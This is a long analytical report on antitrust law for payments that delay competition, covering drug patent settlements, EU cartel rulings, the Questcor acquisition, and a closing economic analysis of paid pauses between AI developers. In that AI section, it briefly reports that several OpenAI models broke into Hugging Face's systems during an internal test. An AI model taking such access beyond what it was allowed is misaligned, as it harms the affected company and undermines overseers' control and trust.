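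Even with the FTC's 17 months, Feldman's estimates are about two to three times the FTC's, mainly because the drugs she studied had higher sales. She found them through lawsuits, news reports and similar sources, which tend to concentrate on big sellers. Her $9.7 billion estimate implies that buyers overpaid by about $840 million per drug. The National Law Review reported that the 25 drugs in potential pay-for-delay settlements filed in fiscal 2011 had combined annual sales of just over $9 billion, or roughly $510 million per drug over 17 months. If those drugs are typical, Feldman's average overpayment is more than buyers spent in total on the average drug.

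The same sales figure suggests that the FTC's estimate was too low for 2011. The staff had predicted that payment deals would affect $3.2 billion in brand sales each year, about a third of the actual $9 billion. Multiplying $9 billion by the staff's 77% saving and 1.42 years gives a cost of almost $10 billion, though this may double-count drugs with earlier settlements.

The settlements therefore plausibly cost several billion dollars a year before 2013, but not $37 billion. None of these figures should be read as the current cost. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Policy Proposal* (2017) notes that the FTC's $3.5 billion estimate relied on settlements through fiscal 2008 and predates both Actavis and the decline in suspect deals that followed.

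### Payment deals after 2013

According to the FTC, companies filed no settlements combining payment and delay in fiscal 2004, 14 in 2006, and 19 in 2009. The number reached 31 in 2010, fell to 28 in 2011, and rose to 40 in 2012. PYMNTS reported that nearly half of the 40 included a promise by the brand-name company not to sell an authorized generic.

These open forms of payment became much rarer after the Supreme Court's ruling. The Center for Biosimilars reported that the FTC received 232 final settlements in fiscal 2016, but that fewer contained payment terms likely to harm competition. In fiscal 2017, according to Feldman, 20 settlements included explicit compensation, only three of which exceeded $7 million. None included a promise not to sell an authorized generic.

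The FTC's latest reports, published in January 2025, cover fiscal 2018 to 2021. Companies filed 245 final settlements in fiscal 2018, the most in any year until then, according to the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2018*. They filed around 200 in each of the next three years, so the decline in open payments did not reflect a decline in settlements.

Some companies may have moved to payments that are harder to recognise. Since fiscal 2013, FTC staff have used a separate category, "possible compensation", for terms whose effect they can't judge from the agreement alone. They explained in the FTC's *MMA Reports* (2020) that settlements had become more complex. Limits on how much the generic company may sell, like those in the Revlimid case, became more common in this category between 2018 and 2021, according to MLex's *Quantity restrictions increasingly prevalent in pharma patent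 settlements, US FTC finds* (2025). Karas, Anderson and Feldman, in *Pharmaceutical 'Pay-for-Delay' Reexamined*, also concluded that companies had kept payments smaller and turned to more discreet compensation.

Feldman points out that 80% of the settlements in fiscal 2017 let the generic enter the market early if certain events occurred, such as another generic's launch. About 90% gave the generic rights to patents outside the lawsuit. These figures don't show how many settlements contained a hidden payment. Even without one, a generic company has reason to want rights to the brand's other patents, because the brand could otherwise sue it again.

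Early-entry clauses are more suspicious in theory. Drake and McGuire (2022), in *Most-Favored Entry Clauses in Drug Patent Litigation Settlements*, showed that such a clause can itself be a reverse payment and can delay other challengers as well as the generic that settled. They warned that a court comparing the payment with saved legal costs might wrongly find such a settlement harmless.

The share-price study provides the best evidence that hidden payments continued. All 64 of its settlements came after Actavis, and brands still gained value after the 17 that Drake and McGuire had flagged. The Amitiza settlement shows how a simple count could miss such a deal, because Takeda expressly kept the right to sell an authorized generic. But the other 47 settlements had no significant effect on share prices, so many companies seem to have settled on roughly the terms investors expected.

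### Whether a ban discourages patent challenges

In his Actavis dissent, Chief Justice Roberts warned that generic companies would bring fewer challenges if they couldn't expect a cash settlement. The FTC staff had already considered this in 2010 and expected little effect. Only 24% of settlements combined payment and delay, so a company considering a challenge could not count on being paid. It would still have good reason to challenge a weak patent on a drug with large sales.

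Events before 2005 support the staff's view. According to the FTC, its investigations and lawsuits deterred payment deals from April 1999 through 2004. Yet Helland and Seabury say patent challenges were rare until the late 1990s or early 2000s and rose afterwards. They cite research attributing the rise partly to a 1997 ruling that let challengers earn the 180-day exclusivity without first winning in court, and partly to Barr Laboratories' successful challenge to the patents on Prozac. Barr earned about $368 million from generic Prozac in 2002, 31% of its revenue. Generic companies may still have hoped that courts would allow payments again, but a large reward for winning was evidently enough to attract many challenges.

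Evidence from after 2013 is more limited. Feldman cites a 2015 article by Lauren Krickl and Matthew Avery, *Roberts Was Wrong*, which argued that closer scrutiny had sped up generic competition. Two years was a short time to judge this, since patent cases often take longer.

The FTC's later reports contain one figure that could support Roberts. The number of drugs reaching their first final settlement was 44 in fiscal year 2018, 46 in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 21 in 2021. Fewer challenges could explain the fall, but so could slower courts during the pandemic or fewer valuable drugs becoming open to challenge. A better test would compare new Paragraph IV filings before and after 2013 for drugs with similar sales and patents, but none of these studies made that comparison.

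## Payments and pacts condemned without proof of their effects

In Actavis, the Supreme Court refused to presume that reverse payments are illegal, so a US plaintiff must show that the settlement harms competition. EU authorities can often skip this step. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or the effect of restricting competition. An agreement that is harmful enough by nature, like price fixing, is a restriction by object, and the authorities don't have to prove its effects.

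The companies can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They must prove that the agreement improves production, distribution or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

The European Commission and national authorities enforce these rules. Companies can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

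### The European test for drug settlements

The Court of Justice of the European Union first set out its test for reverse payments in *Generics (UK) Ltd and Others v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020). GSK sold the antidepressant paroxetine, known in the US as Paxil. Its patent on the active ingredient had expired, but it held later patents on particular forms of the drug and ways of making it. When generic companies prepared to launch in the UK, GSK settled with them. It paid them and let them sell limited quantities of its paroxetine, and they agreed to keep their own versions off the market.

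In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined the companies a total of £44.99 million over these settlements, according to White & Case's *Court of Justice ruling in Paroxetine*. The companies appealed to a UK tribunal, which asked the Court of Justice when such a settlement is a restriction by object.

The authority must first show that the generic company was a potential competitor. The Court of Justice asks whether the company had taken enough preparatory steps to enter the market soon enough to put pressure on the brand-name company, and whether it faced any insurmountable barrier. A patent is not such a barrier if its validity is genuinely disputed. The brand-name company's willingness to pay is evidence that it saw the generic company as a threat.

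The authority must then examine the payment. According to Mondaq's *CJEU, judgment dated January 30, 2020*, the settlement restricts competition by object if the only explanation for the payment is the companies' wish to avoid competing. Suppose a brand pays a challenger £12 million, of which £2 million covers legal costs and £4 million is a fair price for goods. The authority would ask whether the remaining £6 million was enough to persuade the challenger to stay out of the market.

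That sum doesn't have to exceed what the challenger would have earned by winning in court, because a challenger that may lose will accept less.

The companies can avoid the restriction-by-object label by proving that the settlement had benefits for competition large enough to cast real doubt on whether it was harmful. GSK's settlements had put some cheaper paroxetine on the market, but the Court of Justice thought small or uncertain benefits were not enough. GSK controlled how much the generic companies could sell, so they had little reason to cut prices far. The tribunal upheld the authority's main findings in 2021 but reduced the fines.

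### Lundbeck, Servier and Teva

In March 2021, the Court of Justice applied the test to a Commission decision against Lundbeck, which made the antidepressant citalopram. Lundbeck's patents on the molecule had expired, leaving mainly patents on ways of making the drug. In 2002 it paid four generic groups to stay out of the market and bought some of their stock to destroy it. The Commission fined Lundbeck €93.8 million and the generic companies €52.2 million.

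Lundbeck argued that the generic companies could not be its competitors because a valid patent made their entry unlawful. But a patent on one manufacturing process does not cover others, and nobody knew whether a court would find infringement. The Court of Justice also held that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if it is the first of its kind, rejecting Lundbeck's objection that no authority had condemned this kind of settlement before.

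The case against Servier, which made the blood pressure drug perindopril, raised a harder question about payments in kind. In 2014 the Commission fined Servier and five generic companies a total of €427.7 million. Most of the settlements involved cash, but the generic company Krka received a licence to sell perindopril in seven national markets, mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, and agreed to stay out of Servier's other EU markets.

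The General Court cleared the Krka deal, reasoning that Krka paid a normal royalty for the licence and may have settled because it had come to believe Servier's patent was valid. In June 2024 the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and treated the deal as a division of markets between competitors. It mostly upheld the Commission on the cash settlements but cut one fine from €37.1 million to €34.7 million, according to IEU Monitoring.

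In the Humira case, the Seventh Circuit judged the European and American entry dates separately. The Court of Justice instead looked at the two parts of the Krka deal together and asked what Krka had received for giving up the larger markets. The European approach makes it harder to hide a payment in a licence, but it could also penalise a company that settles on different terms in different countries because its patents are stronger in some than in others.

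The latest ruling, from October 2025, concerns the European side of the settlements over Provigil, whose active ingredient is modafinil. Cephalon's patents on the compound expired in 2003, and its remaining patents ran until 2015, according to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The CJEU and the European Commission strengthen competition oversight*. Teva launched a generic in the UK in June 2005, and Cephalon sued. They settled that year, with Teva agreeing to stop selling its generic and stay out of the market until 2012.

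Cephalon paid mostly through side deals. Among other things, it agreed to buy modafinil's active ingredient from Teva, take a licence to Teva's patents, and give Teva clinical data that Teva wanted. The Commission concluded that Cephalon would not have signed these deals on equally good terms if Teva had been free to compete. Slaughter and May's *European Court of Justice upholds European Commission fine for Teva and Cephalon* reported that the Court of Justice agreed there was no other explanation for the transfers.

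American buyers lost the Bystolic case over similar side deals because their complaint didn't plausibly allege that the brand had overpaid. The Commission had an advantage because it could demand the companies' internal documents before deciding whether to accuse them.

The fines on Teva and Cephalon totalled €60.5 million, according to Macfarlanes' *Wake up call*. This was much smaller than the $1.2 billion Teva made available to compensate American buyers over the same drug, though fines and compensation serve different purposes and the US market was larger.

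### How the European test differs from Actavis

| Issue | Actavis | European test |
|---|---|---|
| Possible entry | The generic's FDA application and patent challenge usually show it | The authority must show preparation to enter and no insurmountable barrier |
| The payment | Large compared with saved legal costs and the value of any services | Large enough to persuade the generic to stay out, after subtracting legitimate items |
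| Market power | Required, though a large payment suggests it | Not required for a restriction by object |
| Patent strength | Usually no need to decide it | Usually no need to decide it |
| Effects | The plaintiff must show harm to competition | No proof needed |
| Benefits | The court weighs them against the harm | They must cast real doubt on the harm, or meet the four exemption conditions |

The Actavis inference measures the payment by what the brand gives up, while the Court of Justice measures it by what the generic gains. In Edlin and colleagues' example of a cheap licence, the payment is $50 million on the American measure but $25 million on the European one. If the payment is in cash, the two measures are equal unless the companies' legal costs differ.

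In practice, most cases under either test depend on whether the companies can explain the payment. An EU authority could have reached the Fifth Circuit's result in Impax in fewer steps. The EU approach is closer to the "quick look" that the FTC asked for and Justice Breyer rejected.

The US and EU tests would differ more for a company without market power. A small brand with many close substitutes might pay a challenger more than it saved in legal costs, perhaps because it misjudged the market. In the US, the brand could argue that the payment had no effect on prices. In the EU, it would have to find another explanation for the payment or seek an exemption.

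### Paying a rival to leave Georgia

US courts are much stricter if the companies have no patent dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990) involved two companies that offered courses for the bar exam, which people must pass to practise law. Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) was the largest US provider. In Georgia it competed with a local company, BRG, and the competition was often intense from 1977 to 1979.

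In 1980 HBJ agreed to leave Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ elsewhere. BRG paid HBJ $100 for each student, plus 40% of revenue over $350, for an exclusive licence to use HBJ's course materials and its "Bar/Bri" name in the state. The price of BRG's course immediately rose from $150 to more than $400.

If revenue over $350 means revenue per student, HBJ would receive $120 from a student who paid $400. BRG would keep $280, almost twice the price it had charged when the two competed. At the old price of $150, BRG would have kept only $50 after paying HBJ, so the fee itself gave BRG a strong reason to charge more.

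Law students sued, and the lower courts ruled for the companies. The courts reasoned that the companies had not agreed on a price and had not split a market in which both had been competing, because BRG took all of Georgia. In a later order in *Jay Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit added that the agreement wasn't a "naked" restraint. It also said the companies weren't competitors, relying on a sworn statement that HBJ no longer competed in Georgia.

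That last argument is circular, because HBJ had stopped competing under the agreement the students were challenging. The Supreme Court reversed without a full hearing. It held that competitors may not divide territories, whether they split a market they share or each take a separate one. The revenue formula and the sudden price rise also indicated that the companies meant to raise prices.

The Supreme Court didn't discuss whether the licence made the restraint ancillary. A company that licenses its name and materials might reasonably promise not to compete with the licensee for a while. But BRG's promise to stay out of every other state where HBJ operated did nothing to make the Georgia licence work. BRG already had its own course, so the licence wasn't needed to bring a new competitor to Georgia either.

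The justices barely disagreed. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented only because he thought the Supreme Court should have heard full argument, and he wrote that the lower court's ruling appeared to be wrong.

### Paying beef processors to close

The Irish beef processors had a better excuse, since their industry had too many slaughterhouses. A 1998 study requested by the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those who stayed compensating those who left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister recommended a compensation fund, though no statute authorized one.

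In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the plan. *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the terms. Companies with about a quarter of the industry's capacity would close. They would promise not to process beef in Ireland for two years and not to use the land for processing for five years. They could sell their equipment only abroad or to the remaining processors as spare parts or back-up.

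The remaining processors would fund the compensation through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each one above it. A processor that usually slaughtered 50,000 cattle a year would owe €100,000. Slaughtering another 10,000 would add €110,000, so a 20% increase in output would more than double its levy.

Ireland's Competition Authority sued to stop the plan. BIDS argued that it wanted to make the industry more efficient. It said total output wouldn't fall, because the remaining plants could process all the cattle, and each remaining company could set its own prices and production. It also argued that the processors had little power over prices, because up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland and four large retailers dominated purchases within Ireland.

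The Court of Justice held that the plan was a restriction by object. It was willing to assume that the processors only wanted to solve a crisis in their industry, but said that an agreement with a legitimate aim can still have an anticompetitive object. Each company must decide independently how to act in the market. Without the plan, the processors could have raised their profits only by competing harder or merging. The plan let them avoid that competition and share the cost of removing their rivals.

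The plan's €11 levy also discouraged the remaining companies from growing, although BIDS described it as the price of taking over customers from those who left. The limits on land and equipment kept newcomers from buying a closed plant, which would have been much cheaper than building one. The Court of Justice rejected the argument that the restrictions were acceptable because they were temporary, saying that this could matter at most for an exemption.

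BIDS could have argued under the exemption that closing idle plants saved money and would benefit buyers. Ireland's High Court had already found in 2006 that the plan didn't meet the exemption's conditions. After the Court of Justice ruled, the Irish Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court to reconsider the benefits, as Claire Waterson explains in *Competition Authority Achieves Favourable Settlement in Long-Running Beef Cartel Case*.

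There was no second ruling because BIDS withdrew its claim for an exemption in 2011 and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to the CCPC (2011), the authority's successor. The case therefore establishes that paying competitors to leave is a restriction by object, but leaves open whether a narrower plan, without the growth levy or the limits on selling plants, could qualify for an exemption.

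### Agreements to slow cleaner cars

Competitors can also agree to slow down without paying each other. If every company would rather avoid an expensive race to improve its product, each benefits enough from the others' restraint to justify its own.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of using their cooperation on smog controls to hinder and delay the devices as far back as 1953, according to Time. The government had encouraged carmakers to develop the devices together. The lawsuit alleged that the companies and the association had conspired to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

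The companies settled after eight months of negotiation by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agreed to. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without charging anyone. Cities, counties and states asked the judge to reject the decree or make the companies admit liability, which would have helped those governments win damages. He refused, and the companies admitted nothing. The case shows what the Justice Department was willing to challenge, but no court decided whether there was a conspiracy or which antitrust test would apply to it.

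The decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced it with a looser *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which still prohibited agreements to delay installing the devices but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It also let the companies file joint statements with regulators, as long as they didn't agree to stop filing their own. The new judgment was due to expire after five years.

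The European Commission made a similar distinction in a 2021 case about diesel cars. Modern diesel cars can inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. In June 2009 they agreed to use small tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 kilometres, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo. That is at most one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A carmaker using twice as much fluid would have needed a tank of 16 to 20 litres, or its customers would have had to refill every 5,000 kilometres. In 2011 the companies agreed to make the tanks even smaller.

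The Commission found that the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. It didn't decide whether their cars met the legal limits, as CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* reported, because companies can restrict competition even if all their products are legal. It also didn't matter whether the companies had carried out the agreement, since the Commission doesn't have to prove the effects of a restriction by object.

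Volkswagen was to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to OCCRP's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Antitrust Violations*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group called the case uncharted territory and said that the Commission had dropped most of its original charges. The companies settled, so they didn't test the Commission's reasoning in court.

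Because the theory was new, the Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about cooperation it did not object to. Its letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), covers several projects:

- The companies could jointly develop software for dosing AdBlue, because each of them set it up separately for its own cars.
- They could standardise the filler neck, which let drivers use any bottle or pump and didn't make the cleaning less effective.
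- They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company remained free to demand more.
- They could focus their joint work on one type of cleaning system, because each remained free to develop and sell others.
- They could agree on a common position about future laws, provided they didn't use the discussions to coordinate what they sold.

In most of these examples, each company could still do better than the others. A shared minimum leaves room to compete above it, but a shared limit on tank size discourages a company that would otherwise have used a larger tank. The letter gives the department's views and isn't a formal decision, so it offers other industries limited protection.

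In both car cases, the agreement allegedly held back a cleaner product, so the companies could not easily defend the agreement on safety grounds. Developers of a dangerous product might try that defense.

### Buying the product that might compete

A company can also stop a potential competitor by buying the product it would have sold. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), Questcor did this to protect Acthar, a hormone drug that treats a rare and serious seizure disorder called infantile spasms. Questcor bought Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 plus modest royalties, when a vial cost $40. In August 2007 it raised the price overnight from $1,650 to $23,269, and by 2017 a vial cost more than $34,000.

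Doctors in Europe and Canada used Synacthen, a synthetic drug that had very similar effects to Acthar and cost far less. Nobody sold it in the US. In 2011 its owner, Novartis, decided to sell the US rights. Three companies made formal offers, each planning to seek FDA approval and charge well below Acthar's price.

Questcor learned in October 2012 that someone was trying to buy Synacthen, and quickly made its own offer. The FTC alleged that Questcor did little research and had only vague plans for the drug. Questcor won in June 2013 by guaranteeing at least $135 million, substantially more than the other bidders, and would probably pay a total of $300 million.

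Questcor could outbid the others because, like a brand that can afford to pay a generic challenger, it had monopoly profits to protect. Acthar's sales passed $1 billion in 2015, so even $300 million was less than four months of revenue.

The FTC and five states accused Questcor of illegally maintaining a monopoly. The states relied on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolization and can apply to one company acting alone, and the FTC relied on its own statute. Neither used Section 1. The payment went to Novartis, which was not selling a competing drug in the US, rather than to any of the companies that had planned to sell one there.

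The FTC admitted significant uncertainty about whether the FDA would ever approve Synacthen. But it argued that the drug was still a "nascent competitive threat", and that removing it could help Questcor keep its monopoly. This argument resembles Breyer's view in Actavis that preventing even a small risk of competition is a harm. It is harder to apply to a drug that had not begun US trials than to a generic that the FDA had already approved, because another owner might have failed to bring the drug to market for reasons unrelated to Questcor.

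Mallinckrodt, which bought Questcor in 2014, disputed the claim that it had shelved Synacthen. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*, it said that no earlier owner had tried to develop the drug for the US and that it was preparing a trial for another disease, Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It also argued that parents would be reluctant to enrol sick infants in a trial when an approved treatment existed.

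These points make it less certain that a cheaper drug would have reached patients. But three companies had studied the same obstacles and still made offers. The FTC also argued that Acthar could have treated any disease Questcor might treat with Synacthen, so a new use for Synacthen would not have created competition between the two drugs.

Mallinckrodt settled in January 2017 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. It agreed to pay $100 million, a little more than one month of Acthar's 2015 sales. It also had to license Synacthen to another company for infantile spasms and a kidney disorder, and tell the FTC before buying US rights to any similar drug. Later that year the FTC approved a sublicence to West Therapeutic Development, about four years after the other bidders had lost their chance to develop Synacthen.

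## How a paid pause between AI developers would work

There is no public record of an AI developer paying another to pause, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for such a payment.

The pauses so far have been one-sided and unpaid. In summer 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported.

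At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A payment might relieve that pressure for the company that receives it.

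### The closest proposals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

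Under this promise, the company that stops receives nothing and helps the leader. OpenAI may no longer be committed to the promise. The principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside for another project, according to Euronews (2026).

Under a Windfall Clause, a developer would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines the idea using a model in which several companies race to build transformative AI. Each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Cutting safety improves a company's chance of winning but encourages its competitors to do the same, and a less safe winner is more likely to cause a disaster.

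Sharing the profits makes winning less valuable. If the prize is worth 100 and the winner must give away 40, the companies are racing for only 60. But the money comes after the race, and no company has to stop to receive it.

A preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), *IAEA Solution*, comes closer to a paid pause. The side that is behind gives up a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager find that this bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

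*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes charging AI labs that want to share computing power and data, rather than paying labs to pause. The labs would pay an intermediary a fee large enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from their faster progress.

The most detailed plan for a pause is by Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and the other developers would hear about the result and stop similar work too. They would resume only after studying the problem and meeting certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

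- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- The developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- The developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

None of these versions requires one developer to pay another. But a pause might hurt some developers much more than others, for example if one is about to release a model and another has just released one. The developer with more to lose might refuse to join unless the others compensated it.

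### What the contract would have to settle

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates (recounted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A paid pause also needs a price, which depends on what the paused developer gives up.

Alaga and Schuett would have developers stop training and releasing the dangerous model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. They are less certain that developers should stop the research itself. This would matter a great deal to a payer, because a developer that cancels its largest training run but keeps experimenting can come back with better methods and recover much of the lost time.

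A paused lab can come back with more chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that uses half its computing power for research gets through this period in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter adds only about four months, partly because the lab's total computing power doubles every six months. A contract might therefore have to limit chip purchases as well as chip use.

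The contract must also specify when the pause ends. A drug settlement can run at most until the patent expires, because other companies can enter freely after that. An AI developer has no such date, so it would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted its rival to wait. A fixed end date makes the total price easy to calculate, but the safety work may not be finished by then. If the pause instead lasts until a model passes a safety test, nobody knows at the start what it will cost. The payer might also want the test to be hard to pass, since each failure keeps its rival away for longer, so an independent body would have to decide what counts as passing.

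Verifying a pause is harder for AI developers than for drug companies, because a developer can't see what a rival is running in a data centre, while a brand-name drugmaker can see when a generic reaches pharmacies. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that may each want to stop if the other does. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep going forever, and disaster becomes certain. Faster news helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. A paid contract could partly solve this problem by having the leader pay in weekly instalments, each due only after an inspector confirms that the rival is still paused.

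Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, or an outside auditor that can read documents and interview employees. Outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) names four organisations, including the AI evaluation group METR, that will independently assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators would have to account for all of a company's large computing clusters, including any it rents, to verify a pause.

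Finally, the companies must choose a form of payment:

- Cash is the simplest, but the paused developer can spend it on chips and staff for its return.
- Shares in the leader give the paused developer a stake in the leader's success, so it has less reason to catch up later.
- Computing power can help the paused developer serve its customers, but the contract would have to stop it from using that power for research.
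- Access to the leader's model lets the paused developer keep its customers by reselling a better product. It could also use the model's answers to train its own.

AI companies already make large deals with rivals for ordinary business reasons. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had also accepted $40 billion in investment from Google and committed to buy $200 billion of Google's chips and cloud services over five years. Two companies could hide a payment for pausing in such a deal by setting the price of the chips too high or too low.

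### The price of a quarter's pause

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developer earns 100 a quarter if its rival pauses and 70 if the rival keeps competing. The rival earns 20 a quarter if it competes and nothing if it pauses.

| Earnings per quarter | Leader | Rival | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Rival pauses without payment | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rival pauses for a payment of 25 | 75 | 25 | 100 |

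The rival will accept any payment above 20, and the leader will pay anything below 30. As in the drug bargain, the companies can agree because competition reduces their combined profit, so the deal is profitable even if the pause doesn't improve safety. Customers lose because they have one fewer developer to choose from and may pay more.

The rival would accept less if it could keep selling its existing models during the pause. If those sales still brought in 12 a quarter, it would need only 8 to make up the difference. The leader would probably gain less too, because some customers would stay with the rival.

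The leader would need another motive to pay more than 30, such as a worry that the rival's work could cause a disaster that would ruin both companies. Suppose the leader's business is worth 2,000, and it thinks the pause would reduce the chance of such a disaster by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth 10 to the leader, so it would now pay up to 40. If the rival's business is worth 400, the same reduction is worth 2 to the rival, so it would accept as little as 18.

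A payment of 35 therefore suggests that the leader wants something besides this quarter's extra profit, but it may not be safety. Customers who switch to the leader during the pause may stay with it afterwards. If keeping them is worth another 15, the leader would pay up to 45 even if it didn't care about disaster. A payment of 25 doesn't rule out concern for safety, because a leader that worries about safety would still prefer to pay less.

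A third developer can make a deal impossible. Suppose the leader earns 50 when all three compete, and most of the paused rival's customers would go to the third developer. The pause raises the leader's earnings only to 58, a gain of 8. The rival wants at least 20 to pause, so they can't agree on a payment. In drug patent settlements, the first generic challenger's 180-day exclusivity can delay other generics, but an AI developer that pauses has no similar way to delay other developers.

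The leader could try to pay both rivals. If pausing both would raise the leader's earnings from 50 to 100, it could afford to give each rival the 20 that rival would have earned. But once one rival has paused, the other's agreement is worth 42 to the leader, and that rival can hold out for most of that. The leader could avoid this problem with contracts that take effect only if both rivals sign. It would still have to consider developers elsewhere. American AI companies fear that slowing down would let China take the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download, and those models would remain available even if the leader paid their developers to pause.

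Other developers also limit the safety benefit. Gan considers three labs, each spending half its computing power on research. If one cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut their research to almost nothing, it would fall to 6%. In this model, stopping one lab therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

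Some companies might gain by slowing down even without a payment. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another economic model, in which a company can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development. A paid contract could make such a commitment more credible, because the company would lose the money if it broke its word.

### When the payer keeps developing

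In the example, only the rival stops. Whether this reduces the danger depends on what causes it. In Gan's model, each company's research adds to the risk, so stopping one company removes some of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that the risk depends on how far the most advanced company has moved ahead of safety research. On that assumption, paying the second-place company to stop doesn't directly reduce the risk, because the risk comes from the leader's model.

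The payment could still help indirectly, because a leader with no close rival can spend longer testing its models without being overtaken. But it can also use its higher profits to buy more chips and move faster. The contract in the example restricts only the rival, so the public would have to trust the leader to use the extra time well.

Companies that have fallen behind may be the most tempted to take risks, which would be a reason to pay them to stop. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

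A simple game is weak evidence of how a large company would behave. If the result does apply to companies, it also shows a problem with paying only the rival. The rival will be even further behind by the end of the pause, and may be more willing to take risks to catch up.

### When both developers pause

If the leader pauses too, it can't use the time to extend its lead, so it has less reason to pay for the rival's absence. But both companies save money on training. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI labs have an incentive to spend every dollar they earn on the next training run to stay ahead. It cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. A lab that stopped alone could save this money only by letting its competitors catch up.

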